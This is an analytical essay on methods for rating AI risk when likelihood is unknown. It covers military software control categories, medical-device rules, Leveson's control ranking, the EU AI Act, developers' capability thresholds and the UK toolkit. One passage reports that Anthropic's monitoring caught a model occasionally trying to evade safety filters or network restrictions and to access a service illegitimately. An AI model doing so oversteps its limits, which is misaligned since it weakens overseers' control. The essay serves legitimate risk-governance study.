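Wisakanto and colleagues consider writing down assumptions as important as the estimates, since a safety claim may fail if an unstated assumption is wrong. The ransomware figures, for instance, assume a company that handles basic security fairly well. A reader who knows of a less careful company can raise the estimates for the relevant steps and recalculate, which isn't possible with a rating of "medium" alone.

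Writing down assumptions doesn't remove the judgement involved. The framework's website, PRA for AI, acknowledges that assessors may choose different probabilities for the same new scenario, that the examples provided may steer their answers, and that the method may miss unforeseen risks. A thorough assessment also takes a lot of time and expertise, and rapid progress in AI may soon make it outdated.

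A risk model is most useful when it shows people which guesses they can replace with measurements. In the five-step example, measuring one step exactly reduces the uncertainty from a factor of 12 to 9 if the errors are independent, and from 243 to 81 if they are all in the same direction. Measuring three steps exactly reduces it to about 5 in the first case and 9 in the second.

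## Engineering standards that replace or fix the likelihood axis

Before a system goes into use, measurements can replace only some of the guesses in a risk model. Engineers who build weapons and medical devices had this problem with ordinary software long before they used AI, and they still had to decide which programs to check most carefully. American military engineers rate how much control a program has instead of how likely it is to fail. Medical device makers assume the software will fail. Leveson proposes rating how well people can control each danger.

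### How much control the software has

The Department of Defense assesses risk for most equipment by combining severity with probability, and when measured failure rates exist, it prefers them to verbal probability bands. It makes an exception for software, saying that the probability of a single software function failing is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data. Most programs are written for one application, so engineers can't look up their reliability as they would for a standard pump or valve.

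Military engineers instead place each software function in one of five control categories and combine the category with the severity of the worst accident the function could contribute to. This gives a software criticality index from 1 to 5.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment, with no reliable way for anyone or anything else to step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
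| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment but leaves time for independent safeguards, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Gives commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator, who doesn't have to act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
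| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over dangerous equipment and supplies no safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines how much checking the software needs. At index 1, engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. Index 2 doesn't require the code analysis, and index 3 doesn't require the design analysis either. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires none of these checks.

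The Department of Defense stresses that this table isn't an assessment of risk, although it looks like a risk matrix. But if engineers skip the required checks, they must record the software's contribution to risk as high for index 1, serious for index 2, medium for index 3 and low for index 4. The programme manager then has to decide whether to pay for the checks or prepare a case for formally accepting the risk. Missing evidence therefore leads to a rating without anyone guessing a probability. Assessors using Australia's current AI tool are also told to choose the higher rating when they are uncertain, but the reason for a high rating is easier to find under the American rule because it can be traced to a particular missing check.

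A control category should also be easier to determine than a failure rate, since engineers can read much of it from the design. However, the actual level of control can change while the design stays the same. If an officer is supposed to review every flag from the welfare system but starts approving them unread, the system has more control than its diagram shows. The Department of Defense partly allows for such changes by telling engineers to re-evaluate the categories when they connect older software to a larger group of systems, and to track changes in users and missions after a system enters service.

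### A robot that delivers packages

*Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) applies this method to a hypothetical US Navy system in which two identical robots deliver hazardous and valuable packages to one person. Each robot follows GPS waypoints until it is close to the recipient, and then an image-recognition neural network takes over steering. Some bystanders look much like the recipient from the side, and handing a package to the wrong person counts as catastrophic.

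If the network chooses the recipient and nobody can intervene, the function is autonomous and has index 1. Giving an operator time to stop the robot could make the function semi-autonomous, but the index would still be 1. To reach index 2, the designers might require an operator to confirm the recipient's identity and add independent safeguards against a wrong delivery. The other robot wouldn't be much of a safeguard, because it runs an identical network and could mistake the same bystander for the recipient.

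Nagy and Sivapragasam think engineers probably couldn't complete all the index 1 checks for a machine-learning function. Engineers can review ordinary code line by line and test whether each condition affects the result. A neural network's behaviour depends mostly on numbers it learned in training, and reading them doesn't reveal what the network will do with a new image. Testing every possible input would take too long even for most small systems.

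They therefore recommend giving the AI less control and aiming for category 3 in functions that could cause a catastrophe. They acknowledge that this is harder for AI than for other software, because the AI is often the only part of a system that examines the data and makes a decision.

Reducing the AI's control would solve only part of the problem. At index 2, engineers must still analyse the design, though not the code. Nagy and Sivapragasam list as an open question what such an analysis means when even the developer only partly understands how the network works. If nobody can complete it, the robot's rating falls from high to serious. The lower rating may be reasonable because the network can no longer cause a wrong delivery by itself, but it assumes that the operator and the other safeguards work well. The control category doesn't measure how often a tired operator confirms the wrong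 person.

The American military has been developing checks better suited to machine learning. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) describes fourteen tasks, from setting requirements to testing, in which developers answer questions about the model's safety and reliability. The number of tasks they complete depends on how much confidence they need in the model. In January 2021, Air Force staff also drafted a revision of the standard, and in their cover letter they called the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking". The draft included a separate criticality matrix for AI, but the matrix was unfinished.

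The standard is still in use. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide to military purchasing, says engineers must assess hazards from AI under the standard, but Green found no guidance in the standard on how to do so. The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) is an amended version. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, connect this version with a plan to reduce harm to civilians. They report that a review found 62 gaps in the standard, and that officials had not yet decided whether to revise it, cancel it or adopt one from outside government.

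### Assuming that the software fails

Under IEC 62304, the international standard for medical-device software, developers assume that the probability of a software failure is 1 and classify the system by how much harm the failure could do. In the original 2006 edition, class A was for software that couldn't injure anyone, class B for software that could cause a non-serious injury, and class C for software that could cause death or serious injury. Developers must document a detailed design for every unit of class C software, but they don't have to document the architecture of class A software.

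A 2015 amendment changed the definitions to account for safeguards outside the software. If those safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, the software belongs in class A. Otherwise, its class depends on whether the remaining harm could be serious.

Suppose a program calculates doses for an insulin pump. A large overdose can kill, so the program starts in class C. If the maker adds a separate mechanical limit that prevents dangerous doses, the program may move to a lower class. Nobody has to estimate how often the program miscalculates, but someone still has to judge how reliably the limit works. The method therefore still requires a judgment about likelihood, but for a part that is simpler than the software and may have a track record.

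ISO/TS 24971-2, newer guidance on machine learning in medical devices, excludes large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. A company that builds a medical chatbot can still assume that the chatbot will give a wrong answer. Listing the wrong answers that matter is harder, because a chatbot can be wrong in many more ways than a dose calculator.

American weapons engineers often make the same assumption in fault trees, which are diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)* (Smith, 2018) describes a military handbook's instruction to set the probability of a software error to 1 unless analysis supports a lower figure. When it is set to 1, the calculated probability of the accident depends only on the other failures in the tree.

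Smith assumes that a piece of hardware fails once in 10,000 times and an operator fails once in 1,000. If the software is certain to fail and only an operator can prevent an accident, the chance of the accident is 1 in 1,000. If two independent hardware safeguards would both have to fail, it is 1 in 100 million. If nothing else can prevent the accident, it is certain. He proposes using these results to check whether engineers have put a function in the right control category. For example, an accident that is certain once the software fails suggests that the software is autonomous.

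He then analysed a hypothetical launching system that could fire by accident. Assuming the software was certain to fail, he calculated the chance of an accidental launch as about 1 in a million. When he lowered the probability of software failure from 100% to 10%, that chance fell to about 1 in 265 billion, which made the accident seem about 270,000 times less likely. A drop that large is possible only if the tree multiplied several software failures together as if they were independent. In the experiment with 27 versions of one program described earlier, separately written programs failed together too often for that assumption to hold. Keeping the probability of software failure at 100% prevents an optimistic guess about software from having such a large effect.

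However, the assumption is often far too pessimistic for a forecast. If the welfare system wrongly flagged all two million payments it checked in a year, and officers missed 1% of the errors, it would produce 20,000 wrongful debts. If tests showed that it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of payments, the same officers would let through 20. An agency that uses a probability of 1 for every system also can't tell which of two suppliers' products is more accurate.

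Machine learning also makes it less clear what counts as a failure. A conventional dose calculator has failed if it gets the arithmetic wrong. But a model designed to be right 95% of the time is working as intended when it is wrong in the other 5% of cases. The agency can measure that error rate in tests, and ignoring the result would be wasteful. The assumption is more useful for failures that tests are unlikely to reveal, such as those that follow a change in the format of wage records.

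### How well people can control the danger

Gregorian and Yoo's MIT thesis, *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), gives a further reason to look for alternatives to likelihood. The two military officers, supervised by Leveson, conducted 23 interviews about how the military and its contractors manage risk, and concluded that probability ratings could be entirely subjective. When a project used experimental parts with no reliability data, managers had to make up the failure estimates. Interviewees also described people who filled in risk assessments as a formality or presented them in a way that would please a superior.

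Even a formal reliability analysis can be very inaccurate. Gregorian and Yoo point out that Boeing predicted one battery failure per 10 million flight hours for its 787 airliner. Two batteries caught fire within the first 52,000 hours. If Boeing's figure had been right and failures had been independent, the chance of at least two failures in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000.

Leveson's alternative is to rank each cause of an accident by the strongest control available against it. Gregorian and Yoo turned her ranking into scores.

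| Strongest control available | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Design can eliminate the cause | "Eliminated" |
| Design can make the cause rarer or control it | 3 |
| The system or its operators can detect the problem and respond | 2 |
| Only training and procedures can help | 1 |
| None | 0 |

Leveson replaces likelihood with a ranking of safeguards by strength. For example, a helicopter can lose control if its tail rotor stops working properly. A design with two main rotors and no tail rotor eliminates that cause, while teaching pilots how to recover is the weakest control in the ranking. The Department of Defense already tells engineers to prefer safeguards in a similar order, though not as a substitute for likelihood. It also advises against relying only on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment for the two most severe kinds of accident.

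Her team had used a similar approach in its NASA study, rating how far designers could mitigate each hazard instead of how likely it was. People can make this rating early, while still choosing between designs.

Gregorian and Yoo's matrix keeps severity on one axis and puts the combined score of the planned controls on the other. Each type of control counts only once, so two design changes still score 3, while a design change, a detector and a training course score 6. They would rather use these scores alone, but they paired them with the usual likelihood bands to comply with the military standard. The last column below applies the standard's ratings to those bands.

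| Combined score | Matching likelihood band | Rating if catastrophic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Frequent | High |
| 1 | Probable | High |
| 2–3 | Occasional | High |
| 4–5 | Remote | Serious |
| 6 | Improbable | Medium |

### Problems with the scores

Oddly, a detector and a training course together score 3, the same as a design change that makes the problem much rarer. A rule coded into a separate program and a filter trained on examples would also both count as design, although engineers may be able to prove that the rule works but can only test the filter.

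Gregorian and Yoo also score how severe an accident would be after each control, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (negligible), then average the scores and round down. In one of their examples, a mountain path has a steep drop beside it. A guard rail makes a fall less likely but no less deadly, so it leaves severity at 1. A safety net makes a fall harmless, so its score is 4. With the net alone, the combined severity is negligible and the risk is low. Adding the guard rail lowers the average to 2.5, which rounds down to 2 ("critical"), and the risk becomes serious. The formula therefore gives the path a higher risk with both protections than with the net alone, although Gregorian and Yoo say the two together make the danger negligible.

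That problem comes from the formula and would be easy to fix. The ranking also leaves out how often the danger arises, which is a more basic problem. Suppose a welfare system encounters a confusing payslip 10,000 times a year, and a design feature prevents 99% of the resulting errors, leaving 100 a year. A different fault arises once in 20 years, and the only control is training that works half the time, so it causes an error once in 40 years. The matrix rates the payslip error "occasional" and the other error "probable", which is the more frequent band, although the payslip error happens 4,000 times as often.

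Likelihood can also re-enter an assessment unnoticed. For a pilot who becomes incapacitated in flight, Gregorian and Yoo suggest a sensor that detects this and an autonomous mode that then flies the aircraft, and they count the resulting loss of the aircraft as eliminated. But that is true only if the sensor and the autonomous mode always work. The Department of Defense applies a stricter test, reserving "eliminated" for hazards that can no longer occur.

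### Does careful checking make software safer?

In criticizing the Black Hawk assessment, Leveson argued that rigorous development doesn't prevent accidents caused by flawed requirements. The same objection applies to the military's method for software.

The military's checks cover more than code. Engineers must analyse the requirements at index levels 1, 2 and 3, which include every function that affects safety and could contribute to a catastrophe. The Department of Defense also requires a separate hazard analysis and considers both essential.

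This answers only part of the objection. The Department of Defense says the checks give more confidence that the software will "perform as specified", but a specification can itself be dangerous. Robodebt's specification was to average people's income, so even a flawless program would have produced false debts. An analyst reviewing the requirements might have asked what happens to people with irregular pay, but the instruction to analyse requirements doesn't guarantee that anyone will ask.

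Leveson's own ranking depends partly on careful analysis and testing, the kind of work she doubts. As Gregorian and Yoo quote it, the top level requires eliminating a cause through design "and high assurance", and for software, much of that assurance would have to come from such work.

Her ranking also assumes that stronger controls make accidents less likely. This is very plausible when a design removes the cause, but less so further down the list, where a well-rehearsed procedure could work better than an unreliable detector. Researchers could test the assumption by comparing the control scores of many systems with their later accident rates. Gregorian and Yoo tried their matrix on a hypothetical helicopter, which has no accident record to compare with its ratings.

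### The debt counter under each method

The three methods treat the welfare agency's safeguard, a separate program that stops debt notices after 200 in a week, very differently. Suppose the AI system can send notices itself, and the agency rates wrongful debts as catastrophic because of the deaths linked to Robodebt. The military categories are meant for software that controls equipment, but their logic also applies here.

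The system is autonomous without the counter and has index 1. The counter gives a senior officer a chance to step in after 200 notices, which arguably makes the system semi-autonomous, but the index is still 1, so the agency would have to do the same checks on the AI system. If an officer also had to approve each notice, the system could move to category 3 and index 2.

Under Gregorian and Yoo's scheme, the counter is a design feature and scores 3 points. Having officers check notices for errors would add 2 points, and training them would add 1. The total of 6 would put wrongful debts in the "improbable" band, even if the officers miss a third of the errors.

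If the agency instead assumes that the AI system always fails, all 200 notices the system can send each week without approval are wrong. That is 10,400 wrongful debts a year, assuming the senior officer never approves more. At the rate of known deaths under Robodebt, about one per 144,000 people, these debts would lead to about one death every 14 years. The agency would presumably reject that risk and have an officer check every notice, or set the limit much lower.

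Raising the limit from 200 notices a week to 20,000 would not change the control category or the control score. It would change only the result of the calculation that assumes failure, from 10,400 wrongful debts a year to just over a million. An agency that knows how many decisions its system can make should therefore do this calculation, whichever method it uses to decide how much checking the system needs.

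## How AI laws and developers' policies handle unknown likelihood

The EU's AI Act defines risk much as a risk matrix does, by combining the probability of harm with its severity, but it doesn't specify how to calculate either. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) found no specific method in EU documents, from the impact assessment of the proposed law to the EU's recent guidelines.

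The Act still has to sort systems by risk, and Gasiola and colleagues count three classes. The Act bans systems whose risk is unacceptable, imposes requirements on high-risk systems, and leaves the rest largely alone. Apart from products that already fall under EU safety law, a system is high-risk if its use appears on a list. One listed use is helping judges interpret the law.

The companies the Act regulates do much of the estimating themselves. A provider can take a listed system out of the high-risk class by judging that it poses no significant risk of harm. If the system stays in the class, the provider must identify its risks and reduce them to an acceptable level. In both cases, a lower estimate of likelihood means less work for the provider.

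### Does the Act put severity first?

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a severity-first approach, in which regulators sort systems by how bad the harm would be before considering how likely it is. They contrast this with expected risk, which multiplies each harm's probability by its severity and adds up the results. By that measure, a system that could cause extreme harm might count as minimal risk if the probability were low enough.

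The Act's bans don't seem to follow that calculation. With some exceptions, the police may not use live biometric identification, such as facial recognition, in public places, however rarely it would cause harm. Where the Act mentions probability, Gasiola and colleagues read it as a second step. For instance, the ban on AI that exploits vulnerable people applies only if the system causes significant harm or is "reasonably likely" to.

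The bans support the severity-first reading less than they seem to. A camera that identifies everyone who walks past interferes with their privacy every time it runs, so legislators may have left out probability because they considered the harm practically certain. An expected-risk calculation would also support banning a harm that is both severe and certain. The list of high-risk uses is better evidence, because it includes a tool for judges even if the tool seldom misleads them. The provider can cite that low probability only afterwards, as a reason to remove the tool from the high-risk class.

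A system's class under the Act also depends on factors other than risk. The Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions but allows them for medical or safety reasons, even though the harm to a worker's privacy may be the same. Gasiola and colleagues conclude that the Act weighs the harm against the system's purpose, and then weighs the remaining risk against the burden of regulating it. A "high-risk" label therefore doesn't correspond to any particular cell of a risk matrix.

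### Choosing a convenient probability

Because the Act doesn't prescribe a method, a provider can choose one that gives a low estimate. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking". The simplest way to do it is to report the chance of harm per interaction instead of per year, which exploits the unit problem described earlier.

A provider can also get a low estimate of likelihood by collecting little data. If it treats a harm it has never observed as having a probability of zero, it has an incentive to test less. Suppose the welfare system wrongly flags one in every 1,000 payments, which amounts to 2,000 wrong flags a year. A test of 100 cases has about a 90% chance of finding no wrong flags, whereas a test of 10,000 would almost certainly find some.

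Gasiola and colleagues mention that a cautious assessor could use the upper confidence bound instead, which would reverse this incentive. An agency that had to report the bound would gain from testing more. After 100 clean cases, the 3/*n* rule gives a bound of about 3%, or roughly 60,000 wrong flags a year. After 10,000 clean cases, it falls to 0.03%, or about 600 a year.

A rule based on the upper bound would make a safe system with little testing look dangerous. Gasiola and colleagues note that measuring probability can be especially expensive for small and medium-sized companies, so such a rule would favour large ones. They don't think any single interpretation of probability suits every case, and suggest requiring estimates under several. This would at least show a regulator how much the estimate depends on the provider's choice of interpretation.

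### The code for general-purpose AI

Sorting systems by use gives an assessor some idea of which harms to consider, but it doesn't work well for a general-purpose model, which might both help a judge and write software. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that such models have so many possible applications that their risk is intractable to evaluate. She proposes defining the conditions under which a system should work properly, as engineers do for driverless cars, and assessing its risks under those conditions.

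The EU instead has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act's rules for the models that pose the greatest risks. The code requires them to estimate risk but gives them a wide choice of formats. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it accepts a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format, and its examples include all of the following:

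- a single word, such as "moderate" or "critical"
- a pair of words, such as an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact
- a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros

A stated 1–5% yearly chance of harm is more informative than a rating of "moderate" because only the percentage lets readers check later whether such harms happened about as often as predicted, at least across many such forecasts.

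The code also asks for a safety margin when companies decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for later improvements in the model, tests that miss some of what it can do, and people finding ways around the safeguards. These allowances are sensible, since each of these things could make harm more likely than the assessment suggests. But if the estimate is a word rather than a number, it's hard to tell how large the margin is. A company could rate a risk "moderate" instead of "low" to be cautious, and a reader wouldn't know whether this allowed for a twofold error or a hundredfold one.

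### Capability thresholds in developers' policies

Developers of the most advanced models mostly use capability thresholds, the levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, instead of estimating likelihood. In some policies, they say they will stop development or deployment if they can't put those safeguards in place.

These policies increasingly have legal force. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies that sign the EU code must give their policies to the EU's AI Office. A California law requires large developers to publish theirs and sets fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own policy.

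The table gives examples from three developers. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind examples come from Stelling and colleagues' December 2025 review. The Anthropic example comes from the company's *System Card* for its model Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026 under a later version of the company's policy.

| Developer | Example of a threshold | Harm the policy is meant to prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
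| OpenAI | AI lets developers improve models by a whole generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Anthropic | AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them | Catastrophic damage |
| Google DeepMind | AI reaches a "critical" level in an area such as cyberattacks or AI research | "Severe harm", which the policy doesn't define |

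None of these thresholds includes a probability of harm. OpenAI's example is precise, but it measures how fast AI research goes, and the company doesn't say what chance of killing thousands of people it would accept. Stelling and colleagues reviewed twelve companies' policies and found that none published probability and severity scores for the ways its models might cause harm or stated a maximum acceptable risk in those terms. The review covered only what the companies' documents commit them to, so some companies may estimate probabilities privately.

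A capability threshold is easier to apply than a probability because developers can test a model's abilities before release. But it doesn't account for the people who might misuse those abilities. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to get a model's help with a weapon, the safeguards stop 99% of them, and one in 100 of the rest succeeds in an attack. The chance of at least one attack in a year is then about 10%. If only ten people try, it is 0.1%. Both cases would fall on the same side of the threshold because the model and safeguards are the same.

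Developers could allow for this by tracking how many people are trying and how capable they are. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on monitoring such changes outside their own models. Stelling and colleagues also found that no company set a measurable standard for its misuse safeguards, such as a maximum share of attempts that get past them. In the example above, letting 2% of attempts through instead of 1% would nearly double the chance of an attack.

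Thresholds do help when developers are unsure what a model can do. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident that Opus 5 can help people who have basic training build weapons in the way its threshold describes, but it treats the model as if it can and applies the matching safeguards. It adds that once those safeguards are in place, it matters less whether the model has actually crossed the threshold. This resembles the medical-device rule of assuming that software will fail. An unnecessary safeguard has drawbacks, but this approach lets developers act before they know whether a model has crossed the threshold.

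Treating a model as if it had crossed the next threshold works only if that threshold's safeguards are practical to apply, and a developer can't do this for every model and every threshold. Anthropic's next biological threshold is for models that can replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat a more restricted model, Claude Mythos 5, on automated tests in this area. Anthropic concluded from other evidence that Mythos 5 was still stronger and that Opus 5 had not crossed the threshold.

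### Two exceptions

NVIDIA, which develops models as well as AI chips, does include likelihood in its policy, which scores risk as "likelihood x severity x observability". If each factor were scored from 1 to 4, for example, a hazard with the lowest likelihood and the highest scores on the other two factors would score 16 out of 64. So would a hazard with the lowest severity and the highest scores on the other two. Likelihood could change the score only fourfold, although real likelihoods can differ by a factor of thousands.

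Stelling and colleagues called NVIDIA's scheme sophisticated but saw no sign that it was connected to any account of how a hazard leads to harm. Without that connection, an assessor has no obvious way to choose a likelihood level for something that has never happened.

Cohere, another developer, rates the likelihood and severity of various harms in words. It excludes radiological and nuclear risks, and the risk of AI copying itself, partly because the methods for studying their likelihood are immature. Under Australia's current tool, an uncertain assessor would choose the higher rating, whereas Cohere treats poor evidence about a risk as a reason to leave it out. That could be reasonable for a company whose models are far from having the abilities these risks require, but the models' limited abilities would then be a better reason for the exclusion.

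### What "very low" means

Anthropic also rates in words what it calls alignment risk, which is roughly the risk that a model with extensive access to important systems takes harmful actions of its own accord and hides them. These ratings hardly changed during the first seven months of 2026, even though the company's models changed.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Anthropic's rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
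| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | "Very low" |
| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 | "Very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | "Very low" |

Anthropic said it did not believe Opus 4.6 had dangerous, coherent goals or could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. It also pointed to its monitoring, security and audits. These are reasons to think sabotage is unlikely, but they don't establish a particular probability.

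The summary of the Opus 5 card relies mainly on a comparison with Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had already rated as very low. Anthropic says that Opus 5 is no more capable overall and shows no new worrying tendencies. Opus 5's ability to act covertly didn't reduce the company's confidence.

The summary does include one relevant rate. When Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company, it found occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. These occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, about as often as with Mythos 5. Anthropic says the model was trying to complete its user's task, not pursuing goals of its own.

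That rate is useful for spotting changes between models, but an assessor can't convert it into the probability of a catastrophe. At a million outputs a day, 0.01% would be 100 daily incidents, nearly all of them presumably harmless. The risk that Anthropic calls "very low" is of a much rarer event, and an assessor would need to know what fraction of small violations could turn into one.

Comparing each model with the last avoids the need to know the absolute risk, but small increases can accumulate. If each of ten new models were 20% riskier than the one before, the tenth would be about six times as risky as the original model, even though each could truthfully have been described as only slightly riskier than its predecessor.

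Anthropic does disclose increases in risk. Its *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 says the model's alignment risk is higher than that of earlier Sonnet models, and the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes a similar qualification that Opus 5's risk is higher than that of models released before Mythos Preview. So "very low" covers more than one level of risk, and a reader can't tell how much the risk could rise before the label changed.

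When a developer corrects a verbal risk rating, readers can't tell how large the error was. The summary of the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 originally called their alignment risk "low". On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) changed this to "very low" to match the detailed section. Readers learned that one of the two labels had been wrong, but not by how much. If the card had used numbers, readers would have known from a correction of 1% to 0.1% that the first figure was ten times too high.

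*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier model's card, praises the card as thorough and honest but argues that it is sometimes more reassuring than the evidence supports. According to the critique, the card repeatedly bases conclusions on comparisons or tests that its own findings call into question. The critique doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

A likelihood range with its assumptions would let outsiders see what they disagreed about, even if, as Anthropic could argue, a single percentage may be as much an invention as a verbal rating. A "very low" risk rating also doesn't show whether it rests on likelihood or consequence. If the worst outcome is a catastrophe, the rating must mean that the likelihood is extremely small. In the Australian matrix of 2024, even a "rare" event with severe consequences is a medium risk.

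### Rating vulnerability instead

In 2023, before most developers had published such policies, Koessler and Schuett's *Risk assessment at AGI companies* recommended that developers use risk matrices but try replacing likelihood with vulnerability when likelihood is too uncertain. A vulnerability is a weakness that makes a system susceptible to harm, and the assessor rates it as low, medium or high.

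The rating depends mostly on which controls exist to prevent the harmful event or limit the damage afterwards, and on how well they work. Koessler and Schuett suggest that assessors also consider whether the threat comes from inside or outside, whether someone intends the harm, and how fast it would happen. They advise breaking a large danger into its sources. For a terrorist attack with a new pathogen, the developer might separately rate how easily users could get around each of the model's safeguards.

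This approach resembles Leveson's ranking of controls and the American military's software categories. Like Leveson's ranking, it leaves out how often the danger arises, such as how many attackers there are. Assessors still have to judge how often a control fails, but a developer can investigate that by having people try to break the safeguards.

Their simpler proposal keeps likelihood but gives it less weight by adding a "global" level above "catastrophic" on the consequence axis. A global harm in the third-highest likelihood band could then get top priority, while a harm two levels less severe would get only second priority even in the highest band. An assessor would still have to choose a likelihood, but a moderate error in that choice would matter less for the worst harms.

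*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) is written for users of a voluntary American framework. It provides a scale for the size of an impact. Under the guidance, companies should document the steps they took to find and reduce any risk that can't yet be measured, and an auditor can check whether they followed those steps. The paper lists consequences as well as probabilities among the things that may not yet be measurable, so it doesn't treat likelihood as the only unknown.

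### The UK government's toolkit

The UK government published its *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) in September for public bodies that build, buy or use AI. The toolkit keeps the ordinary matrix, in which teams score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. A likelihood of 1 means a chance below 5%, 2 means 5–20%, 3 means 20–50%, 4 means 50–80%, and 5 means above 80%.

The toolkit acknowledges that the novelty of AI makes likelihood difficult to estimate and that there is a lack of historical data. It tells teams to combine four methods:

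- Look at data on the service itself, such as how often people use it, how often it breaks down and what mistakes users made in the past.
- Measure the model's accuracy during development.
- Ask specialists in AI, risk and law.
- Try the system in a safe environment and monitor how often problems occur.

These fit the welfare example fairly well. The agency knows how many payments it checks and how often its officers make mistakes, and it can test the AI system on old cases. One measure the toolkit recommends is precision, which here is the share of flagged people who were overpaid. If the system has 95% precision and flags 10,000 people a year, about 500 flags are wrong. The agency would still have to estimate how many of those its officers would catch.

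None of the four methods is much help with a severe event that has never happened. A trial of a few months is unlikely to include one, and the team may then give it a likelihood of 1 because nothing has gone wrong. Because the matrix multiplies likelihood by consequence, a catastrophic event scores 5 if its likelihood is 1 but 15 if its likelihood is 3. An almost certain event with negligible impact, such as a loss of under £10,000, also scores 5.

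The scores can also put risks in the wrong order. A 60% chance of losing £30,000 scores 4 for likelihood and 2 for impact, which multiply to 8. A 4% chance of losing £10 million, if that counted as catastrophic, would score only 5. But the average loss is £18,000 in the first case and £400,000 in the second. A severity-first approach would have ranked the second risk first, even if the team didn't know its likelihood.

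### The case for and against putting severity first

A severity-first approach is attractive mainly because assessors can act without inventing a likelihood. It also saves effort, because they need to study likelihood only for harms that are severe enough. And it gives companies less to gain from choosing a convenient probability.

Assessing severity alone is much less useful for ranking risks that are equally severe. Suppose two faults in the welfare system would each cause $50 million of harm. One has a 10% chance of happening in a given year and the other 0.01%. For either fault, a safeguard costing $1 million a year would halve the likelihood, preventing an average of $2.5 million of harm a year in the first case and $2,500 in the second. An agency that looked only at severity would have no reason to prefer the first safeguard, and might pay for both.

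Gasiola and colleagues would reply that the assessor considers a harm's probability once it passes the severity test, and that a very low probability can move a system into a lower class. This answers the objection when there is some evidence about likelihood. In the example, the two faults would still be in the right order even if each estimate were wrong by almost a factor of 30 in either direction.

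Defenders also question whether spending on a remote harm is wasteful. Some legal scholars regard fundamental rights as moral boundaries that companies and governments may not cross, however favourable the average result. Gasiola and colleagues hold that a harm to the recognised core of such a right always outweighs the system's purpose. A related argument is that averages are a poor guide to irreversible harms, because there is no chance to learn from the first one and do better. EU law has long allowed preventive action under scientific uncertainty in areas such as health and the environment.

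The argument from rights is strongest for what a system is designed to do, such as identifying everyone in a public square, and weaker for accidents. Almost any system used on millions of people has some tiny chance of contributing to a death, so a government that refused to consider probability could launch almost none of them. The argument about irreversible harm justifies spending more on prevention than the average loss would suggest, but the government still has to choose which of many unlikely disasters to spend the money on.

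A severity-first approach can also miss small harms that add up. Suppose a regulator examines only systems that could cause at least $1 million of harm in a single event. One system has a 1% yearly chance of causing $10 million of harm, an average of $100,000 a year. Another makes 10,000 errors a year that cost people $50 each, or $500,000 in total. The regulator would examine only the first. A probability-first approach might do the reverse. Gasiola and colleagues point out that whether regulators consider severity or probability first changes which systems count as high-risk.

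The regulator could fix this by rating the total harm in a year instead of the harm from each event. But it would then need to know how often the errors occur, so it could no longer assess severity before considering frequency.

Severity isn't always easier to assess than likelihood. The European Commission's impact assessment for the Act said that effects on fundamental rights couldn't be quantified, at least not in money. Courts do sometimes put a price on them. An EU court, for example, ordered the Commission itself to pay €400 to someone whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. But that sum is little help in judging how bad it would be to expose a whole country's medical records. Gasiola and colleagues think that ranking harms is often enough, and that court decisions about which right prevails gradually reveal a ranking. That ranking wouldn't yet include a new kind of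 harm, and a company could describe the harm in whatever way made it look milder.

For a novel system, the second step may also fail. If the chance of each $50 million fault could be anywhere from 0.01% to 10% a year, the agency can't use likelihood to decide which to deal with first. It can still compare what the safeguards cost and how much harm they would prevent if the fault occurred. For example, lowering the weekly limit on debt notices from 200 to 50 would cut the number of wrongful debts that can go out unapproved by three-quarters, however likely the fault is.
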